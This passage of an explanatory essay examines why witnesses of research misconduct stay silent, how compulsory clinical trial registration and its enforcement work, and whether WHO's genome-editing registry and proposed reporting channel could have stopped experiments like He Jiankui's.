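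People who have promised confidentiality may think it wrong to break the promise even if they feel no attachment to the offender. University surveys provide little evidence about this, because most of their respondents found out by working nearby. In Gallup's sample, respondents most commonly heard about the conduct from someone else and then saw it or its results themselves. Outsiders such as He Jiankui's confidants usually know only what the researcher chose to tell them, sometimes with a request to keep it private.

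Fear was a prominent reason among the junior researchers who answered Horbach and colleagues. They worried about their careers and about supervisors who controlled their next job, and a few senior researchers expressed the same fear. The letter *Beyond misconduct* reports much the same from most of the people who had contacted its authors, although people who choose to write about misconduct are not a random sample. In the European survey, only permanent staff described bad outcomes for themselves after reporting, in 7% of cases, but temporary staff had reported much less and so had given their employers fewer occasions to retaliate.

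Some witnesses don't know where to report a violation. One assistant or associate professor on a temporary contract wrote, "No idea where I can report this." In the Gallup survey, someone had reported about 70% of the incidents described by scientists who knew whom to tell, compared with 32% for scientists who did not. The second group had only 22 members, and some scientists may have learned whom to tell because they had already decided to report. Even so, an institution can publish a contact name and address at almost no cost.

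People who know where to report a violation may still not report it if they expect the office to do nothing. European respondents described managers who never acted and bosses whom the university always protected. Temporary staff said that nothing had changed in 55% of their cases, compared with 38% for permanent staff. People who run reporting channels think much better of them than people who use them. According to Briefly's *How to tackle research misconduct*, a summary of a news report, 77% of research integrity officers in one survey considered the existing channels effective. Just under 6% of "sleuths", the volunteers who look for flawed papers and report them, agreed. The officers were judging their own work, and the sleuths have reason to remember complaints that led to no action, but a potential whistleblower is more likely to hear the sleuths' view.

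### Whether a duty to report would help

The US National Academy of Sciences tells researchers who witness misconduct that they have an unmistakable obligation to act, while European guidelines tend to leave the choice to the witness. In the volunteer's dilemma, a witness loses c by reporting, and every witness gains b if anyone reports. A formal duty to report, with an expected penalty of d for each silent witness, would make the equilibrium depend on (c − d)/b instead of c/b. With c at half of b and d at a fifth of b, the chance that all sixty witnesses stay silent falls from 49% to about 29%.

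That calculation overstates how much the duty encourages reporting, because it applies the penalty whether or not anyone ever reports. An institution will rarely learn who kept quiet unless somebody else speaks first, and it must then prove what each person knew and when. All sixty people may therefore escape punishment if none of them reports.

Supporters of a duty to report can point to benefits that do not depend on punishment. The duty makes clear whose job it is to speak, and it lets a witness tell an angry colleague that there was no choice. The survey evidence for it is indirect. In the Gallup survey, 71% of the incidents described by scientists who had read their institution's misconduct policy had been reported, against 42% of those described by scientists who had not read it. But the policy may have helped by telling them where to go, or they may have read it because they were already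 preparing a complaint. A proper test would compare reporting before and after an institution introduced a duty, and neither Wells nor Horbach and colleagues made that comparison. Stating the duty is not enough, however, since 37% of incidents went unreported in a country whose leading scientific academy states it firmly.

Researchers seem to want protection for people who report more than a requirement to report. When Gallup asked how to increase reporting, 1,736 scientists made suggestions. They mentioned protection or anonymity for the person reporting 536 times, and requiring or encouraging people to report 124 times. They could be wrong about what would work, but protection directly addresses the reason junior researchers gave for staying silent. A penalty for not reporting would leave them afraid of both their supervisor and the university.

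Opponents also worry that a rule punishing people for keeping a suspicion to themselves would add many weak complaints, which innocent researchers would have to answer. The Office of Research Integrity substantiated only about 6% of the allegations it received from 1994 to 2003, though some of the others may have been true but impossible to prove. Such a rule would also give people a reason to avoid learning about violations. Craig Mello asked He Jiankui not to keep him informed when no law obliged him to report anything, and a legal duty would make that request more attractive. Researchers planning something doubtful might stop asking colleagues for advice, and those colleagues would lose the chance to talk them out of it.

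A narrow duty to report avoids much of this. It could bind only senior researchers with secure posts, who have more power and less to lose, and cover only plans that threaten serious harm to a person. It would still need enforcement. *Compliance ‘more important than education’ on research ethics* (Times Higher Education, 2026) describes an Australian study in which experienced academics were "calculating" about misconduct and responded mostly to the likelihood of investigation and the severity of punishment. If they decide whether to report in the same way, an unenforced duty will change little. The duty would also have to name a recipient with power over the research, which the American confidants' own universities did not have in He's case.

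## How compulsory trial registration works and what it can reveal

Compulsory trial registration requires researchers to describe a study on human participants in a public database, ideally before the first participant enrols. If they comply, anyone can look up what the study will do and who is responsible for it. Registration therefore doesn't depend on witnesses informing on colleagues, as a duty to report violations does.

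Most people who campaigned for trial registration were concerned about suppressed results rather than rule-breaking researchers. In 2004 the drug company GlaxoSmithKline settled a $2.5 million lawsuit for suppressing trial results in which its antidepressant paroxetine increased suicidal thoughts in children. Sim and Detmer (2005), in *Beyond Trial Registration*, cited the case in arguing for a complete public register of trials and the release of all their results. A public entry made at the start of a trial lets doctors notice if its results are missing, which they can't do if the only record is in a company's files. The entry can also expose a study that should never have started, but only if the researcher registers it.

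### What researchers enter and what registry staff check

A trial's sponsor has to register it. The sponsor is the person or organization that takes responsibility for the trial, and can be a drug company, a university or a single doctor. Sponsors can choose from many registries, the largest of which is the American ClinicalTrials.gov. WHO's International Clinical Trials Registry Platform collects records from the registries WHO accredits, but WHO doesn't register trials itself, as PAHO (2024), its regional office for the Americas, explains.

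WHO defines a clinical trial as any research that prospectively assigns people to a health-related intervention to evaluate the effects on their health, and the journal publisher BioMed Central repeats this definition for its authors. Interventions include surgery and counselling as well as drugs. WHO's *International Clinical Trials Registry Platform (ICTRP)* page adds that the definition includes everything from Phase I, the small early studies that test a treatment's safety, to Phase IV, the studies of treatments already on the market.

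A full entry has the 24 items in WHO's Trial Registration Data Set. The sponsor names itself, the funders, the countries of recruitment and a principal investigator, whose telephone number and postal address it also gives. It describes the condition, the intervention and who may take part. It states how many participants it wants and when the first one enrolled or will enrol. It must also say how and when it will measure each main outcome, so that nobody can quietly substitute a more flattering one later. The remaining items include the completion date, a summary of the results and any plan to share data.

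Only one of the 24 items concerns ethics review. The sponsor enters the approval's status, its date and the committee's contact details. The status can be "Approved", "Not approved" or "Not Available", so a sponsor can complete the entry while admitting that no committee has approved the study.

Registry staff check the registration form more than the study itself. At ClinicalTrials.gov, they look for missing, contradictory or meaningless answers and return entries that need correction. They do not establish that a study is safe or scientifically sound, and the website carries a warning that a listing does not mean the government has evaluated the study. Some registries ask further questions. The Chinese registry, for example, asked He Jiankui about his ethics review and consent. But staff who have only the sponsor's documents will struggle to recognize a forged approval or a false description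 of the procedure.

Sponsors can revise an entry after publication, but the registry keeps the earlier versions, so anyone can compare them for signs of deception. *Trials that turn from retrospectively registered to prospectively registered* describes a search through 147,377 old versions of 11,908 entries for trials whose sponsors had registered late and then changed the start date so that registration appeared to have come first. The search found 235 such trials, or 2.0%, while the researchers had expected 5% or more. In two-thirds of them, the sponsor changed the date after the trial had ended. Some of these changes may correct honest mistakes.

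### Who requires registration

Medical journal editors did the most to make trial registration normal. In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose members included the editors of *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that they would consider a trial for publication only if its sponsor had registered it. Sponsors of trials that began enrolling from July 2005 had to register them before enrolling the first participant. Older trials had until September 2005. Zarin, Tse and Ide, who worked on the registry ClinicalTrials.gov, found that its entries rose from about 13,000 in May 2005 to about 23,000 in October.

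The response was impressive for a rule that no legislature had passed. The rule worked because journal editors controlled publication, which researchers wanted. It therefore has little influence on a company that doesn't need a journal article or a doctor who wants to keep the work secret.

The World Medical Association added registration to the Declaration of Helsinki in 2008. Under the declaration, researchers should register clinical trials in a public database before recruitment begins, and later revisions extended this to all medical research on people. The declaration covers studies that the editors' rule may miss, but it is a professional norm, and breaking it carries no penalty.

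American law has penalties but covers much less. The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 requires sponsors of certain trials to register on ClinicalTrials.gov and to post their results there within a year of the primary completion date, when researchers take the last measurement of the main outcome. Sponsors have until 21 days after the first participant enrols to register, so they can obey the law and still register retrospectively. The government took a decade to explain precisely which trials the act covered, in a rule that took effect in January 2017 and allowed fines of more than $10,000 a day.

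Congress limited the duty largely to trials of FDA-regulated products with some connection to the United States. It left out Phase I trials, as an FDA press release notes, although a new and dangerous technique would normally first be tested on people in one. The Good Men Project's *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency* estimates that slightly less than a quarter of all clinical trials fall under the act. The act covers very few trials abroad. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* counted 1,468 trials whose results were overdue by WHO's standard in October 2020 and judged that American law required results from four of them. Four is probably too low, because the count did not reflect a February 2020 court ruling that extended the duty to older trials.

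The European Union makes registration part of the approval process for medicine trials. Under its Clinical Trials Regulation, which has applied since January 2022, a sponsor submits one application through an online portal. National authorities and ethics committees decide on it there, and the portal publishes details of the trial from the same file, so a sponsor cannot obtain approval and then forget to register. The regulation also forbids gene therapy trials that would alter a participant's germline, which gives the authorities a clear ground for refusing one. It covers only medicines, so it does not require sponsors to register trials of surgical techniques or diets.

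### How many sponsors post their results

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre describe *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020) as the first assessment of compliance with the 2017 rule. They downloaded the whole registry repeatedly between March 2018 and September 2019 and wrote a program that applied the rule to every entry. Of 316,342 trials, 4,209 were due to report. Sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722 of these (40.9%) and at some point for 2,686 (63.8%). The share reported on time stopped improving in July 2018.

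Companies were more likely than universities and hospitals to report on time, with about three times the odds after adjustment for other characteristics. Sponsors with many registered trials also did much better than those with few, probably because they employ people to handle the paperwork. US government bodies had the worst record, with 31.4% of trials reported on time.

Three researchers with a computer program identified 2,487 breaches of federal law without an informant, a subpoena or a visit to a laboratory. They could do this because the sponsors had supplied the evidence themselves, including the completion date used to calculate the deadline. The law holds sponsors responsible for the accuracy of their entries, so a sponsor that appears late because of its own mistake is still in breach. The study covered only registered trials, so the 40.9% figure does not measure how many sponsors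 never registered.

The newest figures are somewhat better, though not strictly comparable. In April 2026 the FDA announced that 29.6% of the studies "highly likely" to be covered had no results on the registry. TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial results*, a post by a group that campaigns for open trial data, gives 21.5% from an independent tracker. The two estimates differ partly because of the law's wording. TranspariMED says the agency must search each trial's files to establish whether the law applies to it. DeVito and colleagues also found that the registry withholds one relevant field to protect commercial secrets.

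On 30 March 2026, the FDA sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. If a message has no effect, the agency can send a preliminary notice, then a formal Notice of Noncompliance, and after a further 30 days it can seek a fine. In July 2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page listed eight formal notices and no penalties. Russo (2026) reports in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* that the agency sent notices to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October.

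Individual notices seem to work. The first went in 2021 to Acceleron Pharma, which had published the results for an abandoned cancer drug behind a paywall but had not added them to the registry. TechTarget's *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results* reports that the company added them after the agency threatened a fine. Ocugen received a notice in 2022 about an eye drug that had failed its main test, and supplied the data within the 30-day deadline.

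Experts disagree about whether reminders are enough. In an article carried by The Good Men Project, DeVito said that notifying sponsors might scare enough of them into reporting, without lawsuits or public notices. TranspariMED reports that Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania wanted the agency to "just drop the hammer" and impose fines. Reminders take few resources, and the agency has too few staff to examine thousands of trials individually, so trying them first was sensible. They will become less effective if the agency still does not fine sponsors who ignore them.

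All eight trials in the July table have a ClinicalTrials.gov number. The agency can also punish a failure to register, but every sponsor it had named by then had registered the trial at some point. A sponsor who had never registered would have been harder to find.

### How many register late

For detection, the share of trials registered prospectively, before enrolment begins, matters more than the share with results, because a late entry cannot prevent anything that has already happened to participants. The share registered prospectively varies widely. *Publication bias in trials registered in the Australian New Zealand Clinical Trials Registry* found that it was only 48% among 1,970 trials from 2007, 2009 and 2011. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found 64% among 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017. At German university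 hospitals, the share rose from 33% in 2006 to 75% in 2018, according to *Institutional dashboards on clinical trial transparency for University Medical Centers*.

The editors' rule probably contributed to this encouraging trend, but editors do not enforce the rule consistently. *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* (2026) followed 176 trials that researchers submitted to the journal between 2019 and 2021 without registering them prospectively in an approved registry. The researchers had registered 146 of the trials late, had not registered 23 at all, and had registered the other seven in a registry that the ICMJE did not accept. *The BMJ* published one of the 176. Other journals published 154, and nearly two-thirds of the published papers appeared in journals that claimed to follow the ICMJE's recommendations. Researchers openly acknowledged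 the problem in only 24 papers.

An author rejected by one journal can therefore expect to publish in another, usually within about a year. The threat of rejection that made registration normal in 2005 is weaker than it looks, at least for authors willing to accept a less strict journal.

Late registration is also too common to be much of a warning sign. In the *BMJ* sample, the median delay between the first participant and registration was 193 days, and the middle half of the delays ran from 64 to 538 days. He Jiankui registered 516 days after his first consent meeting, which would have put him within that range. A program that flagged late entries would have flagged his, along with thousands of others from researchers who were merely disorganized. The content of his entry exposed him, and a person had to read it to notice.

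### Comparing approvals with registrations

To detect an unregistered trial, an official needs a second list to compare with the registry, such as ethics committees' records of the studies they approve. Every study then falls into one of four groups: those on both lists, those only in the registry, those only in the committees' records, and those on neither.

| | In a trial registry | Not in a trial registry |
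|---|---|---|
| **Approved by an ethics committee** | Anyone can read the entry and check it against the approval | The comparison reveals that the entry is missing |
| **Not approved** | The comparison reveals that the approval is missing | Neither list contains the study, so the comparison reveals nothing |

Several research teams have started with approved trials and checked whether they were registered. *Nonregistration, discontinuation, and nonpublication of randomized trials* examined plans for randomized trials that committees in Switzerland, the United Kingdom, Germany and Canada had approved in 2012. Excluding duplicates, trials that were still running and 15 that had never started left 326 trials. *Towards full clinical trial registration and results publication* reports that about 6% of these had no registration and 84% were registered prospectively. In its own Swiss sample, about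 9% were missing from the registries and 78.4% were registered prospectively.

The team behind the 2012 figures repeated the study with the same committees for trials approved in 2016, again under the main title *Nonregistration, Discontinuation, and Nonpublication of Randomized Trials*. They could not find a registration for 20 trials, or 5.8%. Registration had evidently not become much more complete in four years, although they caution that some of the 20 may never have recruited anyone.

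These cohorts are better evidence about missing registrations than any study of the registries themselves, because trials did not have to be registered to enter the sample. They may still make researchers in general look more compliant than they are, because the committees had agreed to open their files to outsiders and all four countries have well-established systems of ethics review. An earlier review, which the Swiss study cites, found that between 2% and 79% of randomized trials were unregistered, depending on the medical specialty.

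An ethics office could compare its approved trials with the registry without much work. Twenty missing entries among roughly 345 approved trials would mean twenty enquiries, and most would turn up ordinary explanations, such as an investigator who forgot to register or a trial that lost its funding and never began. Occasionally the office would find someone with a reason to avoid attention, and if it made the comparison every few months, it could do so while the trial was still running. Research teams have usually made the comparison years later, which still measures compliance but is too late to protect anyone.

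Starting from the registry is harder. An official would ask the named committee to confirm each entry that claims approval. This could expose a forged approval if the official used contact details from an independent source and the committee's staff answered honestly. ClinicalTrials.gov alone had more than 300,000 entries in 2019, from committees all over the world, so nobody could check them all by hand. Checking the riskiest few hundred a year would be feasible.

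### Why the comparison cannot count hidden studies

Statisticians have a method for estimating how many cases two incomplete lists have both missed. Ecologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back and see what fraction of a second catch carries marks. If half the fish in the second catch are marked, the first catch probably included about half the fish in the lake. For studies, the corresponding formula is:

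studies on neither list ≈ (studies only on the approval list × studies only in the registry) ÷ studies on both.

In a hypothetical country, 300 trials are on both lists, 20 are approved but unregistered, and 15 are registered but unapproved. The formula gives a reassuring estimate of one hidden trial (20 × 15 ÷ 300).

The estimate is also unreliable, because the method assumes that being on one list makes a study neither more nor less likely to be on the other. That may be roughly true of forgetful researchers. But a researcher who is hiding an experiment keeps it off both lists, and nobody can count the studies that are on neither. If ten such researchers were at work in the invented country, the three numbers in the formula would not change and the estimate would still be one.

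Additional lists help if they record something a secretive researcher cannot easily do without. Funders keep lists of the trials they pay for, and *Challenges for funders in monitoring compliance with policies on clinical trials registration* reports that all 175 publicly funded trials on the UK Medical Research Council's list were in a registry. Someone planning a forbidden experiment, though, would look for private money. Journals have records of submitted manuscripts, which is how the 23 unregistered trials in the *BMJ* sample were found, but by the time a manuscript arrives, participants have usually had the treatment. Hospital purchasing records, laboratory orders and patients' bills would be harder to avoid and would exist earlier. Most of them are private, however, and an analyst would have trouble telling an experiment from ordinary care.

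### Automatic registration in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has tried to keep the two lists from diverging. Since January 2022, the Health Research Authority, which manages ethics review of health research in England and works with its counterparts in the rest of the UK, has sent details of newly approved medicine trials to the ISRCTN registry. Sponsors no longer have to remember to register these trials, and officials don't have to look for missing entries.

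For the trials it covers, this should nearly eliminate the group that researchers found in the 2012 and 2016 cohorts. It also makes the record more trustworthy, because the registry doesn't have to rely on the sponsor's word, and perhaps a copy of a letter, for the ethics field. The authority supplies that information, and only a real approval triggers an entry, so a forged letter produces none.

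The system has two limits. It began with medicines, but many unregistered trials test something else. It also creates entries from approvals, so it cannot register a study that nobody has approved. An unapproved study would be slightly easier to notice if every legitimate medicine trial in the country had an automatic entry, because a nurse or patient who searched for theirs and found nothing would have good reason to ask why. That depends on patients knowing that the entry should exist, and few probably do.

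### Clinics that registered to look legitimate

Some businesses have used registration for the opposite of its purpose. Clinics in the United States and elsewhere sell injections of what they call stem cells for arthritis, lung disease, blindness and many other conditions, usually without evidence that the injections work. In *ClinicalTrials.gov, stem cells and "pay-to-participate" clinical studies* (2017), Leigh Turner, the bioethicist who criticized the silence of He's confidants, found that some of these businesses had listed studies on the American registry in which participants had to pay, often thousands of dollars, for an unproven procedure.

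Registration gave the clinics free advertising on a government website. Patients with serious illnesses search ClinicalTrials.gov for experimental treatments, and many assume that an official has examined any study listed there. A clinic can strengthen that impression by linking to the entry from its own website. Turner argued that the registry should screen studies more carefully before listing them.

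Kuriyan, Albini and colleagues (2017) described in the *New England Journal of Medicine* three women with macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision, who each paid a Florida clinic $5,000 for injections of cells derived from their own fat. The clinic injected both eyes on the same day, which few careful researchers would do with an untested treatment. All three women lost most or all of their sight. At least one believed she was taking part in a trial listed on ClinicalTrials.gov, although the consent form she signed did not mention a trial.

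These businesses could appear in either of the registered groups in the table of approvals and registrations. Some had ethics committee approval, so comparing the two lists would not have flagged them. Their entries did help to expose them, since Turner could search the registry, identify the companies and read their descriptions of what they were doing. But he was one academic working in public records, and patients had been reading the same entries as invitations, because a public registry exposes a study only to readers who know enough to distrust it.

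### The herpes vaccine that was on neither list

William Halford, a microbiologist at Southern Illinois University, avoided the lists more thoroughly. He believed that a live but weakened herpes virus would make an effective vaccine, and he was impatient with the safety rules. In 2013 he injected people with the virus in hotel rooms near his university. In 2016 Rational Vaccines, a company he had co-founded, gave the vaccine to about twenty people, most of them Americans, on the Caribbean island of St Kitts. Neither the FDA nor an ethics committee oversaw the injections.

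Kaiser Health News, an American non-profit news service, reported on the St Kitts trial in August 2017, two months after Halford had died of cancer. The company had openly promoted the trial's results and attracted investors, among them the billionaire Peter Thiel. The reporters revealed that nobody independent had reviewed the trial's safety. The authorities on St Kitts then said they had not known about it. That November, Kaiser Health News revealed the hotel injections, drawing on participants' accounts and emails. The university, which had at first distanced itself from the offshore trial, acknowledged to federal officials that there had been serious violations of the rules.

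Comparing approvals with registrations could not have caught the hotel injections, which had neither. The people who could have reported them were the participants, who had herpes, wanted a cure and had reason to value their privacy. Their experience did not become public for four years. The St Kitts trial became public within about a year, largely because the company wanted money and attention. He Jiankui was exposed in a similar way, because he wanted to publish a journal article. Researchers who want recognition eventually have to describe their work to somebody, but they can usually wait until the risky part is over.

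### Whether registries should police research

People who run or study registries could fairly object that this is too much to expect of a registry. Most of the 24 items in the WHO data set help readers interpret a trial's results, and registry staff are not inspectors. In *How to Get All Trials Reported*, Goldacre (2015) treats registration as a way to get the methods and results of every trial to doctors, researchers and patients, and he proposes an audit to show whose results are missing. By that standard, a late entry is much better than none, and an entry stating that the trial has no ethics approval is valuable information.

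If registry staff refused every entry without a verified ethics approval, or passed each one to the police, researchers with something to hide would have a stronger reason to stay away or lie. Outsiders would then lose entries like the one that exposed He Jiankui. Honest researchers would wait longer for registration, which might make them register late more often. The delays would be worst in poorer countries, where ethics committees may be slow to answer emails.

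Using registration as a test of honesty can also be unfair. *Investigation of trial registration as part of a research integrity assessment* applied such a test to 188 trials of COVID-19 treatments, to decide which ones reviewers of the evidence should trust. It marked 51 for exclusion, 12 because they were unregistered and 39 because they were registered late. But 16 of those 39 were registered within 30 days of starting, during an emergency when many people were working in haste. A strict rule is easy to apply and may discourage carelessness, but it doesn't distinguish a month's delay from an attempt to conceal something.

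The objection is strong against turning registry staff into investigators, but weaker against letting other people use the registry to investigate. DeVito and colleagues found thousands of breaches, and Turner found the pay-to-participate studies, without needing the registry to refuse any entries. Ethics authorities could compare their approvals with the registries several times a year at modest cost, since they already hold the approval records and the registries are public. The registry for genome-editing trials that WHO's expert committee discussed in 2021 could make this comparison easier in that field by leaving fewer entries to read.

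Registries could keep every trial public but mark its ethics approval as unconfirmed until the ethics committee itself confirms it. A clinic that had invented its approval would then get less credibility from its listing, and a patient, a journalist or an uneasy colleague would know to ask the committee whether it had approved the trial.

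## The World Health Organization's genome-editing registry and proposed reporting mechanism

WHO launched a registry of genome-editing trials in 2019. In 2021 its expert committee advised WHO to improve the registry and help create a confidential channel for reporting dangerous or illegal work. In May 2026 WHO's overview page on genome editing still listed no such channel.

The committee had 18 members and made nine recommendations to WHO, which did not have to follow them. The third concerns registries, the fifth concerns reporting, and the ninth is to review progress.

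### A registry built from other registries

WHO's genome-editing registry takes its entries from other registries, not directly from researchers. Researchers register a trial with a national or regional registry, WHO's International Clinical Trials Registry Platform collects the entry, and a search picks out the trials that use genome editing. WHO calls the result a central database on its page *Human Genome Editing Registry*, but it works more like a filter on other registries' records. A trial therefore appears late in WHO's registry if the researcher registers it late, and doesn't appear at all if the researcher never registers it.

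In a disclaimer on its *Human Genome Editing (HGE) Registry*, WHO states that it does not endorse the trials and is not responsible for the accuracy of the records. The committee called failure to register "a fundamental violation of the principle of responsible stewardship of science", but there is no penalty for it.

WHO describes the registry's scope inconsistently. According to the registry page, the pilot phase covers both somatic and germline trials. According to the committee's 2021 report, the registry focuses on somatic trials and should add heritable ones if anyone approves them in future. The two descriptions may produce the same list, because Biopolitical Times' *WHO Asserts Leadership on Human Genome Editing* counts 70 countries that prohibit heritable editing and none that permit it. But they differ for an unapproved heritable trial like He Jiankui's, since he broke a norm by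 not registering it only if the registry covered such trials, as the first description implies and the second does not.

The registry was small in July 2021. GEN, a biotechnology news magazine, and Biopolitical Times both reported 126 trials, and Biopolitical Times added that only 28 of the records were more recent than 2018. Advisory Board (2021) repeated a New York Times figure of 156, all somatic. WHO's registry page gave no total in June 2026. Even if the registry has grown several times over, a few experts could read every entry, which nobody could do with the hundreds of thousands on ClinicalTrials.gov.

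### What the committee wanted to add

The committee recommended that WHO include a trial in its registry only after the appropriate ethics committee had approved it, because clinics had used other registries to make unproven stem-cell treatments look legitimate. It also wanted national registries to label trials with a standard keyword, such as "human genome editing". Without one, a search can miss a trial whose sponsor names only a newer technique, such as base editing or prime editing.

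A small expert committee would then read the entries regularly, keep the search terms current and highlight trials of concern. Margaret Hamburg, the committee's co-chair and a former head of the FDA, told GEN that registries should have such a vetting mechanism.

Requiring approval could defeat the purpose of looking for suspicious trials, because WHO would remove the most suspicious ones from view. The committee responded that WHO should say publicly when a trial might raise concerns because it did not meet the criteria for inclusion, but it left those criteria for others to write. It also did not explain how WHO would confirm that an approval was genuine, and an expert who read He Jiankui's entry would have found an approval with seven signatures.

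The committee also proposed a second registry, for laboratory research. It would cover experiments on human embryos, and on sperm, eggs or their precursor cells when researchers meant to make embryos from them. Trial registries leave out this work because it has no participants. A laboratory registry could give much earlier warning, since researchers have to practise editing embryos before transferring one to a uterus. The committee wanted scientists to develop it with WHO's support and left open who would host it. On its registry page, WHO instead promises to cover this research in a second phase of the existing registry, which it still described as a future plan in June 2026.

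Journals and funders were supposed to make researchers comply. Axios' *World Health Organization calls for strong gene editing framework* (2019) reported this hope after the committee's first meeting, and Axios' *Pressure mounts to keep tabs on powerful biotechnologies* (2021) reported that the committee's final reports repeated it. Journals would refuse papers about unregistered research, and funders would require registration for their grants. Petrie-Flom Center's *Gene Editing* (2019), from a health law centre at Harvard, objects that these measures cannot work on independently funded scientists who do not want to publish.

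He Jiankui fitted half of that description. According to Medical Xpress (2021), he said he had paid for the experiment himself, so no funder could have withheld a grant. But he registered it because he wanted to publish in a journal.

### The proposed reporting channel

The fifth recommendation would have mattered more in He's case, because dozens of people knew of his plans long before he registered anything. Under it, WHO's Science Division would lead an effort to bring together several sectors, which would then develop a channel for confidential reports. WHO could therefore follow the recommendation fully even if the sectors never created the channel.

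The proposed mechanism would take reports of genome-editing work that might be illegal, unregistered, unethical or unsafe. The committee wanted a clear way to report, a transparent process for investigations, and support and protection for people who raised concerns. At least initially, people would report to WHO, which would pass each concern to the partner best placed to investigate or impose discipline. The partners would include national regulators, health ministries, scientific academies, journals, professional societies and funders.

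The committee preferred a network because it thought no single organization could cover everything. For example, a nurse in one country may learn about a clinic in a second country that belongs to a company in a third. The committee wanted the channel to work wherever the research took place and wherever the person reporting it lived. A network can also use powers that WHO lacks. A regulator may be able to inspect a clinic, and a journal can refuse a paper. The committee also had a practical reason for its preference. It found little desire to create new institutions, partly because resources were short.

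When a warning reaches several organizations in a network, such as a regulator, a journal and a funder, each may assume that another is dealing with it. Having WHO receive reports first would help if WHO also recorded which partner had taken the case and later asked what had happened, but the recommendation does not give WHO that task.

The committee was uneasy about the word "whistleblowing". It noted that the term was originally meant as a kinder description of people called "traitors" or "rats" but had since become pejorative itself, and suggested an alternative such as "speaking up". The choice of word may affect who comes forward. Several of He's confidants thought of themselves as advising a younger colleague, and someone in that position might pass on a concern but balk at becoming a whistleblower.

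The committee also wanted the eventual mechanism to cover emerging technologies in general. This wider scope would make its staff easier to justify, because they would have more work, but it would also require experts in more fields and contacts in more agencies.

### The academies' design

Schaefer and colleagues had already called for an international reporting mechanism in 2020, because the people He Jiankui confided in had no obvious place to report him. That is a reason to create a channel for reports, but it leaves open who should investigate them and what an investigator could do.

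A commission convened by the US National Academies of Medicine and Sciences and Britain's Royal Society made a more specific proposal in *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020). It called for a "highly visible, easily discoverable" body to which people anywhere could bring concerns about work in any country. That body would inform the national regulator, which would investigate. The commission wanted to protect complainants' anonymity and to keep the details of a complaint private until it had been investigated.

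| | WHO committee, 2021 | National Academies commission, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Anyone, wherever they are based | Anyone, about work in any country |
| Who receives the report | WHO, at least initially | An international body that nobody has yet chosen |
| Who investigates | The most appropriate partner in the network | The national regulator, where there is one |
| What power follows | Whatever that partner has, such as a regulator's penalties or a journal's refusal to publish | The regulator's own powers, and public disclosure |
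| Protection for the person reporting | Confidentiality, with support | Anonymity |

Confidentiality usually means that the recipient knows who made a report but does not tell others. With full anonymity, even the recipient doesn't know. Anonymity suits a frightened junior researcher, but it makes follow-up questions harder unless the channel lets the recipient and the reporter exchange messages. Neither arrangement protects a reporter who can be identified from the details of the report. If He Jiankui had told only one person about a particular failed transfer, a report that mentioned it would have identified that person to him.

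The academies' commission said it knew of no exact precedent for an international channel open to everyone. The nearest example it found was the World Anti-Doping Agency's channel, through which anyone can report a suspected doping violation. Sport has an advantage because its governing bodies have agreed on common rules and can ban athletes from competing, while no comparable body can ban a scientist from every laboratory in the world.

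The commission's final recommendation would allow people to report work that departs from "established guidelines or recommended standards", as well as work that breaks a law. This is useful in the many places where legislators have not addressed heritable editing, but those places may also have no regulator to investigate. The commission cites a 2018 survey by the International Federation of Fertility Societies that covered 89 of the 132 countries believed to offer assisted reproduction. Only 64% of the responding countries had legislation regulating assisted reproduction. Some of the others may supervise clinics by other means, but in roughly a third of the countries surveyed, the body handling reports would have no obvious legal authority to contact.

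### What exists in 2026

When the committee's reports came out on 12 July 2021, WHO announced plans to convene a small expert committee on the registry's next steps and a wider group to develop the reporting mechanism. Science Africa reprinted the announcement.

In May 2026 WHO's overview page listed the committee's two main reports, the registry, the Director-General's 2019 statement and the records of the committee's work. It listed no reporting channel or review. The committee had asked for the review to start within three years and last no more than 18 months. Counted from July 2021, the review should have begun by July 2024 and finished by January 2026.

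WHO could still have done the review internally or as part of its broader work on the responsible use of life sciences. The missing reporting channel is harder to excuse. Even if one exists, it would do little good, because a worried scientist would not have found it on WHO's main page on the subject.

### Would it have stopped He Jiankui?

The registry would probably not have protected the twins, even with all the committee's additions, because He Jiankui posted his entry weeks after their birth. Regular checks by experts might have exposed him a few days before Antonio Regalado did, but the second woman was already pregnant by then. A laboratory registry could have given earlier notice that he was editing embryos, but he could have registered that work truthfully without disclosing his plan to start pregnancies.

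A reporting channel would have had a better chance. Matthew Porteus learned of the plan in January or February 2018, and the successful transfer took place in late March. A report from him would have left about one to three months for WHO to contact the Chinese authorities and for an official to ask the hospital about its approval. The official could have made the first enquiries in a day. Stephen Quake received the approval document in June 2017, and a report from him then would have left nine months.

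The choice of which official received the report would have mattered. He Jiankui's text message about a "Mayor Xie" suggests that someone in local government may already have known of the project. If so, an enquiry sent to Shenzhen might only have warned him. WHO could have written to the National Health Commission in Beijing instead. The ethics committee chair had past ties to He's company, so a careful investigator would also have asked the other members whether they had ever met to discuss the study.

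All of this assumes that somebody would have used the channel. A channel can make reporting more worthwhile by making it more likely to succeed. Suppose, as an invented example, that a scientist is 70% sure a breach is real, and that the harm to him from reporting it would equal 25% of the value he places on stopping a real breach. If he thinks a report has only a 30% chance of working, its expected benefit is 0.7 × 0.3, or 21% of that value, so he stays silent. If a well-known channel raises that chance to 70%, the expected benefit is 49% and he reports. A new office would need some successes before anyone gave it a 70% chance.

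Better odds would not have led everyone to report. Quake believed that a hospital had approved the study, and Craig Mello asked not to hear any more about it. A channel that accepted questions as well as accusations might have suited Quake better, since he could have sent in the approval to be checked. The committee's recommendation uses the word "concerns", which is broad enough to include such a question, and WHO could say so on the form.

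### Companies that want to edit embryos

The private embryo-editing companies of 2025 and 2026 pose a different problem. A company that openly seeks investors and staff for embryo editing has no secret plan for a confidant to reveal, but outsiders still need to know whether it keeps to its announced limits, such as doing only laboratory research or waiting for legal permission. Employees, suppliers and partner clinics are most likely to know if it doesn't.

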